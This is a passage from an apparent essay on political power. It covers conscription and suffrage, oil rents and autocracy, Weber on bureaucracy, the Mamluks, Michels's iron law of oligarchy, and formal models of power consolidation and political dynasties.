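But the same law excluded women under 30, including many who had worked in munitions factories, and New Zealand had given all women the vote in 1893 without a major war. Governments also conscripted people without sharing power with them. Russia called up about 15 million men during the First World War under a tsar who had kept most of his authority. Black Americans fought in both world wars, while Southern states prevented most of them from voting until the 1960s. Fear of revolution may also explain some extensions of the vote, and its effects are hard to separate from those of war, since the Russian Revolution took place only months before the British reform.

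Andreski treated commanders' control over their soldiers as a separate factor, which helps explain these exceptions. Conscripts have little bargaining power if officers can punish each man who refuses to serve, but they gain it when they can refuse together, as Russian soldiers did in 1917.

### Governments that live on oil

If rulers share power because they need taxpayers, rulers with another source of income should share less. Oil provides a test, because a government can earn a great deal from it while employing few people and taxing almost nobody. Economists call such income a rent.

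Kuwait shows how the mechanism might work. Before oil, its ruling family depended on money from the merchants. The merchants won an elected council in 1938, but the ruler soon dissolved it. In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), the political scientist Jill Crystal argued that after oil exports began in 1946, the merchants largely gave up their claim to political power in return for a share of the new wealth. Oil did not end all bargaining, since Kuwait elected a national assembly in 1963.

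The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea more widely in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. He suggested that oil allowed governments to keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for larger security forces. It might also bring wealth without the education and new occupations that help people organise.

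In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with older differences between countries. A country with a weak government may have few other industries and so depend heavily on oil, and it may have been autocratic long before it produced any. Haber and Menaldo followed 168 countries, some from as far back as 1800, and found no overall tendency for a country to become less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In some tests, higher resource income went with slightly more democracy.

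Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that a single average over two centuries hides a change in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit in many oil-producing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and prices soared. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data but allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after this change. They found that oil made countries less likely to become democratic in the later period.

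Haber and Menaldo's method is better at removing fixed differences between countries, but the reply gives a good reason to expect that the effect changed. The most plausible conclusion is that oil income under a government's control helps existing autocrats stay in power. It does not usually destroy established democracies. Norway, for example, remained one after it found oil. The evidence also does not establish that autocrats survive because they depend less on taxpayers, since the same money pays for police, subsidies and jobs.

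Some rulers have similarly escaped the bargain over military service. Tilly noted that before the twentieth century, a state that neglected war was likely to disappear. But during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave or sold weapons to friendly governments, which could then concentrate on controlling their own people.

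## How officials and leaders come to control organisations

A ruler who lives on oil money and imported weapons can ignore most of his subjects, but he still needs clerks to keep his accounts and officers to pass on his orders. These people learn things he doesn't know, and they have interests of their own. Members of trade unions and political parties have a similar problem with their leaders. They delegate work they cannot do themselves, and the people who do it may end up deciding what the organisation is for.

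### From household servants to salaried officials

Weber contrasted two ways of staffing a government. In one, patrimonial rule, the ruler governs his territory as an extension of his household. Medieval European kings, for example, relied on household servants such as the chamberlain and on the marshal, who originally looked after the horses. As Weber described them, these servants had no fixed area of responsibility. They did whatever the ruler asked, rose if he liked them, and gave way whenever he chose to decide a matter himself.

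Kings also used the household to justify their power. The sociologist Julia Adams, in *The Rule of the Father*, quotes James I of England, who compared a king's power over his subjects to a father's power to enrich or disinherit his children. Adams argues that noble families, whose own standing depended on descent, recognised each other and the king on these terms, and that this helped them form lasting pacts.

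Patrimonial rulers often had trouble paying their officials. Weber's *Bureaucracy* (1922) describes how an official could turn his post into property. An official who lives on grain from the ruler's stores goes unpaid when the ruler is weak, so he starts taking grain directly from the people in his district. The ruler may then give him the right to collect the taxes there. If the official may keep 20 sacks and must hand over the rest, he can collect 100, report 90 and keep the extra 10. If he must hand over 80 and may keep the rest, he has a reason to squeeze 120 out of the villagers. After a generation or two, his family may treat the district as its own. Rulers who needed money for a war sometimes sold offices, and Britain let army officers buy their commissions until 1871.

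A bureaucracy, in Weber's sense, separates the job from the person who does it. Officials have fixed duties and a place in a hierarchy, follow general rules and keep written files. They qualify through training, work full time for a salary, and own neither the post nor the equipment. Weber thought this arrangement spread mainly because it was faster, more precise and more predictable than any other. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that his account is an ideal type, a deliberately pure model. Weber's own historical examples, such as New Kingdom Egypt and imperial China, kept strong patrimonial elements.

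### Machinery that works for anyone

A conqueror has to win over or replace each vassal, because vassals are loyal to a particular lord. Salaried officials are loyal to their office, and Weber thought that an occupying army therefore needed to change only the people at the top, since everyone, including the occupiers, wanted the administration to keep running. He gave the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who had removed every independent-minded minister. When Bismarck resigned in 1890, he was surprised that the remaining ministers carried on as if nothing much had happened.

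The same qualities make a bureaucracy hard to abolish. An official depends on it for his living and cannot stop it by himself. The public depends on its work and has nobody else with the training to do it. Weber argued that even if the files were destroyed, officials and subjects would still have the habit of obeying and could rebuild the old order. He therefore called followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin naive for hoping to end domination by burning the files. People who want to escape a bureaucracy usually have to fight it by building a bureaucracy of their own.

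Weber inferred that coups would replace revolutions, because taking over the top of an existing bureaucracy is much easier than creating a new one. The Russian Revolution partly supports this, as the Bolsheviks had promised to smash the old state but soon employed many of its officials. Still, Weber exaggerated when he called a fully bureaucratic system of rule "practically indestructible", since he also held that a bureaucracy needs a continuous income. Roman administration in Britain disappeared within decades after the empire stopped paying its soldiers and officials there in the early fifth century.

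### Records and the tax collector

Written records also changed what a government could demand. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott argued that rulers try to make society "legible", arranging people, land and goods so that an official who has never visited a place can count and tax them. Villagers knew who farmed which strip of land and how much it yielded, but an outsider did not. Even units of measurement varied, so that in eighteenth-century France a pint was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. A tax collector from the capital had to rely on local notables, who could easily hide their friends' fields.

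Fixed surnames, land maps and standard measures let a ruler govern without relying on local people's help. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue. Officials sent different pages to different towns, so in some places nearly all the surnames began with the same letter. Once each person was listed under the same name on the tax roll and in the court records, people found it harder to avoid their obligations.

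Officials record only what they need, and people change their behaviour in response. From 1798, France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an inspector could count without going inside. Peasants built houses with fewer openings, and Scott thought this damaged their health for more than a century.

Records add to a state's infrastructural power, but they don't determine who controls that power. Modern democracies hold far more information about their citizens than any pharaoh held about his subjects, and a farmer can use a land register to prove that a field is his.

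### Rulers who know less than their officials

A ruler may know very little of what is in his officials' files. Weber compared a ruler facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and thought it made no difference whether the ruler was a king, a president or a parliament. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them. An absolute monarch is in some ways worse off than a constitutional one, because he knows only what his officials tell him and has no public criticism to learn from. Officials protect their advantage by keeping secrets, and resist parliaments that try to investigate for themselves.

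Officials can be indispensable without ruling. Weber pointed out that slaves were indispensable to slave economies, and this gave them no power. An official's power depends more on whether the ruler can replace him if he disobeys. The ruler usually can if plenty of other people want the job, and officials without property can seldom afford to lose it. In Prussia, the officials who could defy the king for long came from influential families whose support he needed.

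Rulers found several ways to keep their officials dependent. Some made experts sit together on a council, where each could expose the others' mistakes. The shah of Persia had telegraph officials report provincial events directly to him, bypassing the local authorities.

Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), China's emperors barred magistrates from serving in their home provinces and normally moved them after a few years, so they had little time to build up a following. But magistrates often did not speak the local dialect and depended on clerks who did. The clerks were local men who stayed for years and charged the public unofficial fees. They gained from rotation because it kept magistrates weak in their districts.

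Examinations let an emperor choose officials for their learning instead of their birth, but Weber argued that in China they made him dependent on another group, the educated men who could pass. The years of study required also favoured families with money. Weber attributed the modern demand for diplomas to a wish to limit the number of candidates for good jobs.

Slaves and foreigners seemed safer to rulers as officials because they had no powerful relatives nearby. The encyclopedia entry *patrimonialism* defines such rule partly by its use of staff who have no power base of their own. Eunuchs had the added advantage of being unable to father heirs. But in ninth-century China, eunuchs commanded the palace armies and chose most of the emperors.

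### Slave soldiers who took the throne

From at least the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought young Turks from the Central Asian steppe to serve as soldiers. A slave soldier, or Mamluk, owed his training and career to his owner, whereas free-born commanders often had the backing of a tribe or family. Slave soldiers could still turn on their rulers, as Turkish guards did when they murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, but rulers kept buying them because they fought well.

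In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of Mamluks and housed many of them on an island in the Nile. He died in 1249, while a French crusade was invading the country. The Mamluks helped to defeat the crusaders, but the new sultan, al-Salih's son Turanshah, began giving important posts to followers he had brought with him. The Mamluks killed him in May 1250. Within months a Mamluk named Aybak became sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

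Al-Salih had found soldiers without local relatives, but by training them together he had given them ties to one another. Their loyalty to him was also personal, so his son did not inherit it. The Mamluk sultans had the same trouble, since a new sultan would buy his own Mamluks and also have to deal with his predecessor's.

The Mamluks filled their ranks largely without inheritance. Their sons were free-born Muslims and could not normally join the elite regiments, so commanders kept importing boys from abroad. Some sultans did pass the throne to their sons, and one family held it for most of a century. Weber observed that the Mamluks, though formally slaves, monopolised government as completely as any feudal nobility.

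Voters also have to control officials, so democracies often elect them for short terms. Weber doubted that this gave ordinary people much control, because an elected official's career depended on the party bosses who had chosen him as a candidate. In theory, members of a democratic party can choose its bosses too.

### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a few leaders come to control organisations even when the members are committed to equality. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, which wanted to make the German state democratic. It was the first socialist party to reach a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), and Michels had been active in it from 1902 to 1907.

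He begins by arguing that workers organise because they are weak on their own, and that a larger organisation can achieve more. But ten thousand members cannot meet whenever a decision is due. If each spoke for one minute, a single debate would last almost seven days without a break. They therefore appoint delegates to act for them.

At first, members control their delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a leader needed four fifths of the votes to win office, and written authorisation signed by every member to negotiate with employers. Early English trade unions often chose delegates by lot or had members take turns. These methods stopped working once the job required giving speeches, keeping accounts and knowing labour law.

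Organisations then began to train professionals. From 1906 the SPD ran a school in Berlin for party and union officials. Michels counted 141 students, of whom 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Those who went back were often resentful.

Full-time leaders gain advantages that ordinary members cannot match. They know the organisation's business, while members receive only summaries. They also control its money and newspapers, and can travel at its expense to put their case. Michels found that most members were content to let the leaders run the organisation. These members stayed away from committee meetings but turned out to hear famous speakers.

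The leaders' interests change as well. A factory worker who becomes a paid official lives more comfortably, and losing the post would be a financial disaster. He and his colleagues protect each other, and if a rival becomes dangerous, they can offer him a place among them. They come to put the organisation's survival first because their livelihoods depend on it. Michels later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War. He didn't think the leaders were corrupt, and believed most of them meant well.

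In Johnson's sequential hierarchy, families settle their views before a wider meeting. If Michels was right, this arrangement is unlikely to stay free of rulers once the same people always attend the wider meeting.

### Did the leaders betray their members?

Weber, Michels's mentor, raised several objections in a letter of December 1910 (Hugo Drochon, *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, 2020). He argued that power does not always make leaders cautious, since the Jacobins of the French Revolution stayed radical after they became powerful. He also argued that domination can run in both directions. A shoemaker has some power over Weber because he knows how to make boots, but Weber has some over the shoemaker because he pays for them. Party members likewise have some power over their leaders because they vote, take part in debates and pay subscriptions.

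This second objection considerably weakens Michels's evidence. Most SPD members seem to have wanted better wages and conditions more than a revolution. If so, the leaders were following the members when the party shifted from revolution to gradual reform, a shift Michels saw as proof that the leaders had escaped the members' control.

Michels also generalised from limited experience. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* traces many of his descriptions of party life to what he had seen himself. Drochon adds that Michels's local branch, in the university town of Marburg, consisted mainly of craftsmen, many of them printers who deferred to educated men like him. Workers in the big industrial cities were more defiant.

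John May's *Democracy, Organization, Michels* (1965) went further and argued that Michels had given a favourable account of how organisation and democracy fit together. A party that starts under one charismatic founder may indeed involve more people as it acquires committees and officials. But May's reading is hard to reconcile with Michels's statement that professional leadership is "the beginning of the end" for democracy.

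### A union with two parties

The best-known exception to the iron law is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two established parties that competed for office, its leaders lost elections fairly often, and its members took an active interest in union politics.

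*On Organizations and Oligarchies*, Tolbert and Hiatt's review of research since Michels, describes what Lipset and his colleagues thought had kept the printers' union democratic. Members could force a referendum, so leaders could not keep an issue off the agenda. They elected leaders directly rather than through a small body of delegates whom the leaders might win over. Union officials earned little more than printers, so losing office meant only a small drop in pay. Printers also worked odd hours and spent much of their free time together, often discussing union politics. Past conflicts had made opposition respectable, and because the union had two parties, some members outside office also had political experience.

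The study shows that the law has exceptions, but Tolbert and Hiatt note that the study cannot separate the effects of these features, because the union had all of them at once. Some of the features may also be results of democracy. For instance, members who already control their leaders can keep their leaders' pay low.

Research on worker-run cooperatives points to some of the same safeguards. In 1979 the sociologist Joyce Rothschild-Whitt found that lasting cooperatives kept pay differences small, rotated jobs and shared specialist knowledge. They also made all important decisions together and avoided delegating authority, which is practical only in small groups. Coleman had explained why in 1974. If every member has a veto, nobody can misuse the organisation, but a single member can block any decision, as in the Polish assembly of nobles.

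Having no formal leaders may not help either. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), the American feminist Jo Freeman argued that groups without official leaders end up run by informal circles of friends, whom the other members never elected and cannot remove. On this view, some formal organisation protects members by making clear who holds power.

Other cases give good support to the idea that leaders tend to keep an organisation going. The March of Dimes, an American charity, raised money for polio research from the 1930s. After scientists developed a vaccine in the 1950s, the charity had a full-time staff, long-term contracts and thousands of volunteers, but no longer had its original purpose, and it turned to birth defects instead. This fits Michels's prediction that an organisation's survival comes first, although it doesn't show that the staff exploited the volunteers, who may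 well have wanted to carry on.

Tolbert and Hiatt extend the argument to large companies, where shareholders are nominally in charge but managers run the business and know far more about it. Like party members, shareholders are too numerous to supervise the people who act for them.

After a century of such studies, scholars still don't agree on the conditions under which the law holds. The sociologist Darcy Leach argued in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005) that this is partly because they disagree about what counts as oligarchy. Some use the word whenever a few people hold most of the power, while others use it only if those people use the power for their own benefit. A union leader who stays in office for thirty years and does what the members want is an oligarch only by the first definition.

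The evidence better supports a tendency toward oligarchy than a law. Jacobin reaches a similar view, and Michels may have held it himself. His most famous line in English is "Who says organization, says oligarchy", but Drochon points out that he wrote of a "tendency to oligarchy" in the German original.

### Democracy as a continuing contest

Michels ended the 1915 English edition of his book more hopefully than his reputation suggests. He thought democracy produces two partial remedies for oligarchy. Education makes people better able to criticise and control their leaders, and rival groups of leaders, whether in different parties or the same one, limit each other's power.

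Michels illustrated this with Aesop's fable of a dying farmer who tells his sons that treasure is buried in his field. They dig everywhere and find nothing, but the digging improves the soil and they prosper. He thought that people would never find true democracy either, but would gain from the search. He also compared democratic movements to waves that keep breaking on the same shoal. Each movement attacks the ruling group, wins a share of power and joins it, and then a new movement attacks them both.

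Drochon reads these passages as a theory of democracy in its own right, in which democracy consists of the continual challenge to whoever rules. The SPD never achieved its revolution, but it won real improvements for its members by trying. Most theorists look for democracy in institutions or principles instead, such as the conditions by which the political scientist Robert Dahl judged whether a country was democratic.

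The political theorist David Beetham dismissed the fable as self-deception, since the sons dig only because they believe in the treasure. Drochon replies that challengers need not believe in democracy at all. An ambitious group that feels shut out of power has enough reason to attack the people who hold it, much as Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto described in their theories of how elites change.

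That makes the contest more likely to continue but less likely to be democratic. In the 1925 edition, Michels removed the passage about rival parties balancing each other. He also became a supporter of Mussolini, whose government banned all opposition parties in 1926. The printers' two parties could keep competing because the losers stayed in the union and could stand again. Even under fair rules, though, incumbents begin each contest with more information, more money and easier access to the members. Researchers have since tried to model this advantage mathematically.

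## How an existing advantage in power grows

A party leader who controls the newspapers and the money starts each contest ahead, and each win can put him further ahead in the next. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argued that much of politics works this way. He borrowed the term "increasing returns" from economics to describe a process in which each step in one direction makes another step the same way more attractive. Such a process is path-dependent because its early stages limit where it can go later.

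A simple model of path dependence starts with an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle almost anywhere, and the first few draws largely determine where.

An advantage in power can last without growing. If 60 of 100 balls are red and each colour's chance of gaining the next ball equals its share, red's share stays at 60% on average. If each colour's chance were instead proportional to the square of its number of balls, red's chance would be 60² / (60² + 40²), or 69%, and its lead would tend to grow. Likewise, an advantage in power grows only if it brings more than a proportional share of the next gains.

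### Changing the rules and discouraging rivals

Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes four reasons Pierson gave to expect increasing returns in politics. People can achieve little in politics unless others join them, and they live under a dense set of institutions. Politics is also so complex and opaque that mistakes are hard to recognise, and people with authority can use it to increase their advantage over everyone else.

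A party that wins one election can use its authority to reduce the number of opponents who can vote in the next, as Louisiana's Democrats did in the 1890s. In 1896 they defeated an alliance of Republicans and Populists in an election marked by fraud. Two years later they held a convention that wrote literacy and property tests for voters into the state constitution, with an exemption that covered most white men. According to the historian C. Vann Woodward, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

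Rules also influence which skills people acquire. The economist Douglass North observed that where institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. They then have a reason to defend the rules that made piracy profitable.

Rivals may respond to a disadvantage by giving up. Suppose an office is worth 100 to a candidate and a serious campaign costs 8. In an even race, the campaign would raise her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10, so she runs it. Against a strong incumbent, it would raise her chance by only 3 points, so she saves her money. The incumbent then spends less to win. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and it appears both in laboratory contests and in models of companies racing for a patent.

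### Buying back lost power

A change in the rules can also take power away from an elite, for example by giving its workers the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, modelled how the elite might respond. In the model, landowners and workers are in conflict over whether workers can sell their labour freely. The outcome depends on both formal (de jure) and actual (de facto) power, so landowners who lose formal power can gain more actual power by spending on lobbying or armed groups.

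An example shows how this could cancel out a reform. Suppose that controlling the labour market is worth 100 to the landowners, and that each unit of strength costs them 1. The workers' strength varies unpredictably, so x units give the landowners a chance of 1 − e^(−x/10) of getting their way. They buy 23 units, beyond which another unit would add less than it cost, and succeed 90% of the time. The vote then adds 10 units to the workers' strength. The landowners now buy 33 units and still succeed 90% of the time. The reform costs the landowners 10 but doesn't make the workers any more likely to win.

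The landowners in this example would give up if the vote added more than 67 units of strength, because they would have to spend more than 90 for an expected gain of 90. If each extra unit cost more than the last, they would offset only part of the reform. They can organise because they are few and each has a lot to gain, whereas one worker among thousands would have to contribute but would see little of the benefit.

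If political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, the result may be what Acemoglu and Robinson call a captured democracy, in which elections continue but the government chooses economic institutions that favour the elite. Their examples come from the American South, Latin America and Liberia.

Acemoglu and Robinson examined the American South most closely in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*. Freed slaves gained the vote after the Civil War, but the planters kept most of the land. Paramilitary groups such as the White League attacked Black voters and their allies in the 1870s, and state laws made it hard for workers to leave an employer. A low-wage plantation economy lasted into the twentieth century. Formal change was even more frequent in Latin America. The Dominican Republic had 15 constitutions between 1844 and 1896, according to Acemoglu's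 *Marshall Lectures 1* (2009). The encomienda, a colonial grant of Indian labour and tribute, disappeared, but the hacienda, a large private estate, took its place.

These histories illustrate the model but do not test it, because the planters' land might have preserved the old economy even if they had spent nothing on politics. The South also shows that an elite cannot always buy its power back. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 allowed federal officials to register voters themselves. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% within three years. Planters now faced a stronger opponent, and they also had less to gain from cheap labour because machines were by then picking much of the cotton.

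### A contest among many lineages

The landowners in this model start as an elite. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, asked whether competition among many families would produce an elite, and offered the answer as a foundation for Michels's iron law.

In the model, each of N lineages holds an amount of power, x, between zero and a cap. Every generation inherits its predecessor's power, loses some of it to decay and pays to build more. The lineages then compete for a prize worth 1, and lineage i wins with probability

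e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + e^(λx₂) + … + e^(λx_N)).

The parameter λ measures how much power affects who wins. If λ is zero, the winner is random, and if λ is extremely large, the strongest lineage always wins. For a lineage whose chance of winning is p, a small increase in power raises that chance by about λp(1 − p) per unit of power. This effect is largest when p is one half and falls towards zero when the lineage is almost certain to win or lose.

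The cost of building power rises faster than the speed of building, so a lineage that has fallen behind cannot catch up all at once. In one of Papazyan's examples, λ is 2.5, the cap is 1 and each lineage loses 0.1 of power per unit of time. Building at a rate I costs I², plus (0.5 − x)I if the lineage's power, x, is below 0.5. For a lineage at or above 0.5, the marginal cost of replacing the power it loses is therefore 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Its power grows if the marginal value of power is above 0.2 and shrinks if it is below.

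Suppose that three lineages start with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Power | Chance of winning | Value of a little more power | Change in power per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 59% | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The two stronger lineages drive each other up to the cap, while the weakest stops building and falls to zero. The extra charge on weak lineages speeds this up but does not cause it. Without it, the weakest would gain a little at first and then decline as the other two neared the cap. If the middle lineage had started with only 0.2, it would have declined too, leaving the strongest as dictator.

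Papazyan proves that only three kinds of outcome are stable, meaning that power returns to them after a small disturbance. Under equality, all lineages are at the cap on power or all are at zero. Under oligarchy, some lineages are at the cap and the rest are at zero. Under dictatorship, one lineage holds all the power, though possibly less than the cap allows. Other arrangements do not last. If two lineages hold different amounts between zero and the cap, the stronger one gains more from extra power and gives up no more to get it, so it pulls ahead. If they hold the same amount, a small increase for both causes both to keep growing.

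### Why equality at full power fails in large groups

When all N lineages are at the cap, each wins with probability 1/N, so a little more power is worth λ(N − 1)/N². With 11 lineages, this is 2.5 × 10 / 121 = 0.207, just enough to justify the upkeep of 0.2. With 12, the added competition lowers it to 2.5 × 11 / 144 = 0.191, which is less than the upkeep, so they all start to let their power decay.

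Larger groups can support a small oligarchy. A lineage at the cap on power is e^2.5, or about 12.2, times as likely to win as a powerless one, so each powerless lineage adds about 0.08 as much competition as a lineage at the cap. Lineages at the cap stay there as long as the total competition, including their own, is less than that of about 11.4 lineages at the cap. In a society of 100 lineages, three at the cap and 97 powerless ones give a total of 11.0, and the marginal value of power to each of the three is 0.207. With four at the cap, the total rises to 11.9, which is above the limit, and the marginal value falls to 0.193. At most three lineages can therefore share full power.

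"Dictator" is a misleading name for some of these winners. If one lineage out of 100 holds full power, it wins the prize only 11% of the time. Each of the others wins less than 1% of the time, but together they win the remaining 89%. The result is therefore more about who accumulates power than who controls society's resources.

Group size has a very different effect on the model's remaining form of equality, in which nobody holds any power. This state is stable if the first bit of power is worth no more than its initial cost of 0.5. With three lineages that value is 0.556, so they start building power. With four it is 0.469, so nobody starts, and the value keeps falling as the group grows. This state somewhat resembles a foraging band without rulers, but Boehm's foragers stay equal by acting together against upstarts, while these lineages don't find it worthwhile to start building power.

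Papazyan treats this outcome as a trivial case and sets it aside in the main results. Proposition 4 shows that equality at full power fails beyond some group size. Proposition 5 shows that when the cap becomes arbitrarily high, dictatorships and small oligarchies can last in a group of any size. If the cap stays at 1, equality at zero is the only stable outcome in groups of more than 127, because even a single powerful lineage faces too much competition. Raising the cap makes dictatorship stable again, but equality at zero also remains stable. The outcome therefore depends on where a society starts, so the 2024 paper's claim that power "inevitably" falls into a few hands is too strong.

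The required head start can be very large. Among 100 lineages with a cap of 1, if 99 have no power, the remaining one must start with at least 0.90 to become a dictator. With anything less, its power decays to zero. The model therefore explains how a large advantage lasts much better than it explains how anyone first gets one.

Proposition 5 also appears to contain an algebraic error. Its formula gives 24 as the largest number of lineages that can share unlimited power when upkeep is 0.2. With 24 lineages, however, a little more power would be worth only 2.5 × 23 / 24² = 0.10 to each, which is less than the upkeep. The paper's own stability condition gives a limit of 11. The correction makes the stable oligarchies smaller, so it does not weaken the general argument.

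### What the result depends on

The outcome depends most on the size of the prize. In the main version of the model, 100 lineages compete for the same prize that two would, so each can expect very little. In an appendix, the prize grows with the population. Equality at full power then survives in a group of any size if the prize exceeds 0.08 × N² / (N − 1), which is roughly 0.08 per lineage in a large society. For 100 lineages, the prize must exceed about 8.1. If it exceeds about 22, a dictatorship cannot last, because even powerless lineages find it worthwhile to start building.

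Public revenue usually grows with population. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025), a revised version of the paper, Papazyan cites evidence that a larger population has no lasting effect on resources per person. If the prize also grows in proportion to population and is large enough, population growth does not undermine equality. The theory works better for prizes that do not grow with the population, such as a single throne or an oil field.

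The result also depends partly on rising costs, which keep a weak lineage from catching up suddenly, and on the formula for winning. The formula depends on differences in power, so a lineage with 10 units against a rival with 9 has the same odds as one with 1 unit against a rival with none. This seems odd for armies, where having ten soldiers against nine is a much smaller advantage than having the only soldier. But Papazyan shows that equality at full power also fails under much weaker assumptions. Whatever the formula for winning, if a fixed prize is divided equally among more and more contenders, each eventually has too little reason to keep up.

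The lineages in the main model care only about the current generation's prize. If they care enough about the future, the prediction reverses and equality at full power becomes the only stable outcome, because a family makes sacrifices to build up its power for a limited time, while its descendants benefit indefinitely. Papazyan thinks this case offers little insight, but families that build dynasties presumably do so partly for their heirs. Such patience also undermines dictatorship in a different model, by Jee Seon Jeon and Ilwoo Hwang, in which people bargain over resources instead of fighting for them.

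Papazyan's model has no alliances. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, allow them in a contest among three members of an authoritarian regime. Two members may ally to remove the third, even though they foresee that they will turn on each other if they succeed. Sometimes two fight while the third stays out. Alliances can therefore remove a strong member without spreading power more widely, and their effect in a large society is still an open question.

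An enforced limit on power can make dictatorship harder to sustain. In the example, a dictator can last in a group of up to 127 lineages when power is capped at 1, 37 when it is capped at 0.5, and about 1,500 when it is capped at 2. But Papazyan points out that whoever intervenes to enforce the cap becomes another player in the contest. The landowners who bought back their lost power would also have a strong reason to evade the cap.

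### When two sides keep up with each other

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022), Acemoglu and Robinson drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar contest with only two sides, the state and civil society. If the two are closely matched, each keeps building power to avoid falling behind, and both become strong. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. If the state is far ahead, society gives up and the state becomes despotic. If society is far ahead, the state remains weak.

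A strong society can even make the state stronger. With Papazyan's example figures, two evenly matched sides both reach the maximum power of 1. If one side has no power, the other lets its own fall to 0.94 because it has no serious rival. But in a society of 100 lineages, a dictator stays at the maximum because 99 powerless rivals together provide enough competition.

The two models also differ in what makes a gap grow. In a two-sided contest, one side's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so both gain the same from a small increase in power. The leader pulls further ahead only if the stronger side needs fewer resources to add power, as Acemoglu and Robinson assumed. With three or more contenders, the leader gains more from such an increase than those behind, so an advantage can grow even when all of them need the same resources to add power.

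Starting points therefore matter a great deal in both models. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why military threats had different effects in different places. Prussia became more despotic, the Swiss cantons built a state that their citizens could control, and Montenegro's clans prevented a strong state from forming. The comparison fits the theory well, but historians can usually find a difference in starting points once they know how each case ended.

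The models conflict less than they seem, because N is the number of separate contenders, which can differ from the number of people. A country of fifty million with two well-organised sides may behave like a group of two. If one side splits into hundreds of competing families, the same country may behave more like Papazyan's large society. Unions, parties and assemblies may therefore help keep power shared by reducing the number of contenders, although their leaders can then gain power over the members.

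An outside rival can also give a party's leaders a reason to share power. According to Bocconi University, Giovanna Invernizzi and Carlo Prato found that parties sometimes do better in elections when they divide power among their factions. In their model, each faction's effort helps the whole party win, but a faction that expects nothing from victory has little reason to work for it. A party without serious opponents needs its factions' help less.

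### Political dynasties

All these models assume that power helps people gain or keep more of it. This is hard to test, since a family may hold office for generations simply because it is rich, talented or well known. In *Political Dynasties* (2009), Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Jason Snyder tried to get around this problem by studying the US Congress since 1789. They found that members who served longer were more likely to have relatives enter Congress after them.

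They then compared members who had narrowly won their first attempt at re-election with members who had narrowly lost. Such close results are largely a matter of luck, so the two groups should have had similar families on average. The narrow winners served longer and were more likely to have a relative enter Congress later. This is good evidence that time in office itself helped their relatives, perhaps by giving the family a familiar name and useful contacts.

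The effect was not strong enough to close Congress to outsiders, and the share of members who came from political families fell over the two centuries. The effect and the decline can both be real, for the same reason that a lead in the urn can last without growing. Suppose that holding a seat raises the chance that a relative will later win one from 2% to 4%. The family's chances would double, but 96 of every 100 members would still have no relative who later wins a seat.

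The result also does not hold everywhere. Brenda Van Coppenolle made a similar comparison for the British House of Commons in *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons* (2017) and found no such effect, although Parliament has had many political families. In a 2018 study, Jon Fiva and Daniel Smith found none in Norway either. Norwegian incumbents had an advantage in their own next election, but this did not make their relatives more likely to follow them.

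The effect is much larger in the Philippines. Pablo Querubín reported in *Family and Politics* (2016) that candidates who narrowly won their first election were about five times as likely as narrow losers to have a relative in office later. Party control over nominations may explain part of the difference. Norwegian parties choose the candidate lists, so a well-known surname helps less there than in the Philippines, where parties are weak and candidates rely heavily on their families' money and local networks.

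The Philippines also tried to limit these families through its 1987 constitution, which restricted how many consecutive terms a politician could serve. In an earlier study, Querubín found that the limits did little to loosen the families' hold on office, partly because relatives ran for the seats that incumbents had to leave.

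## How rulers keep the support of the people who enforce their rule

A family that holds office for generations still needs other people to count the votes, collect the taxes and protect it. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that even a sultan of Egypt, who might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, had to lead his Mamluk soldiers by their opinion. Soldiers, officials and lenders can stop cooperating, so a ruler has to give them reasons to continue.

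### Dividing the budget

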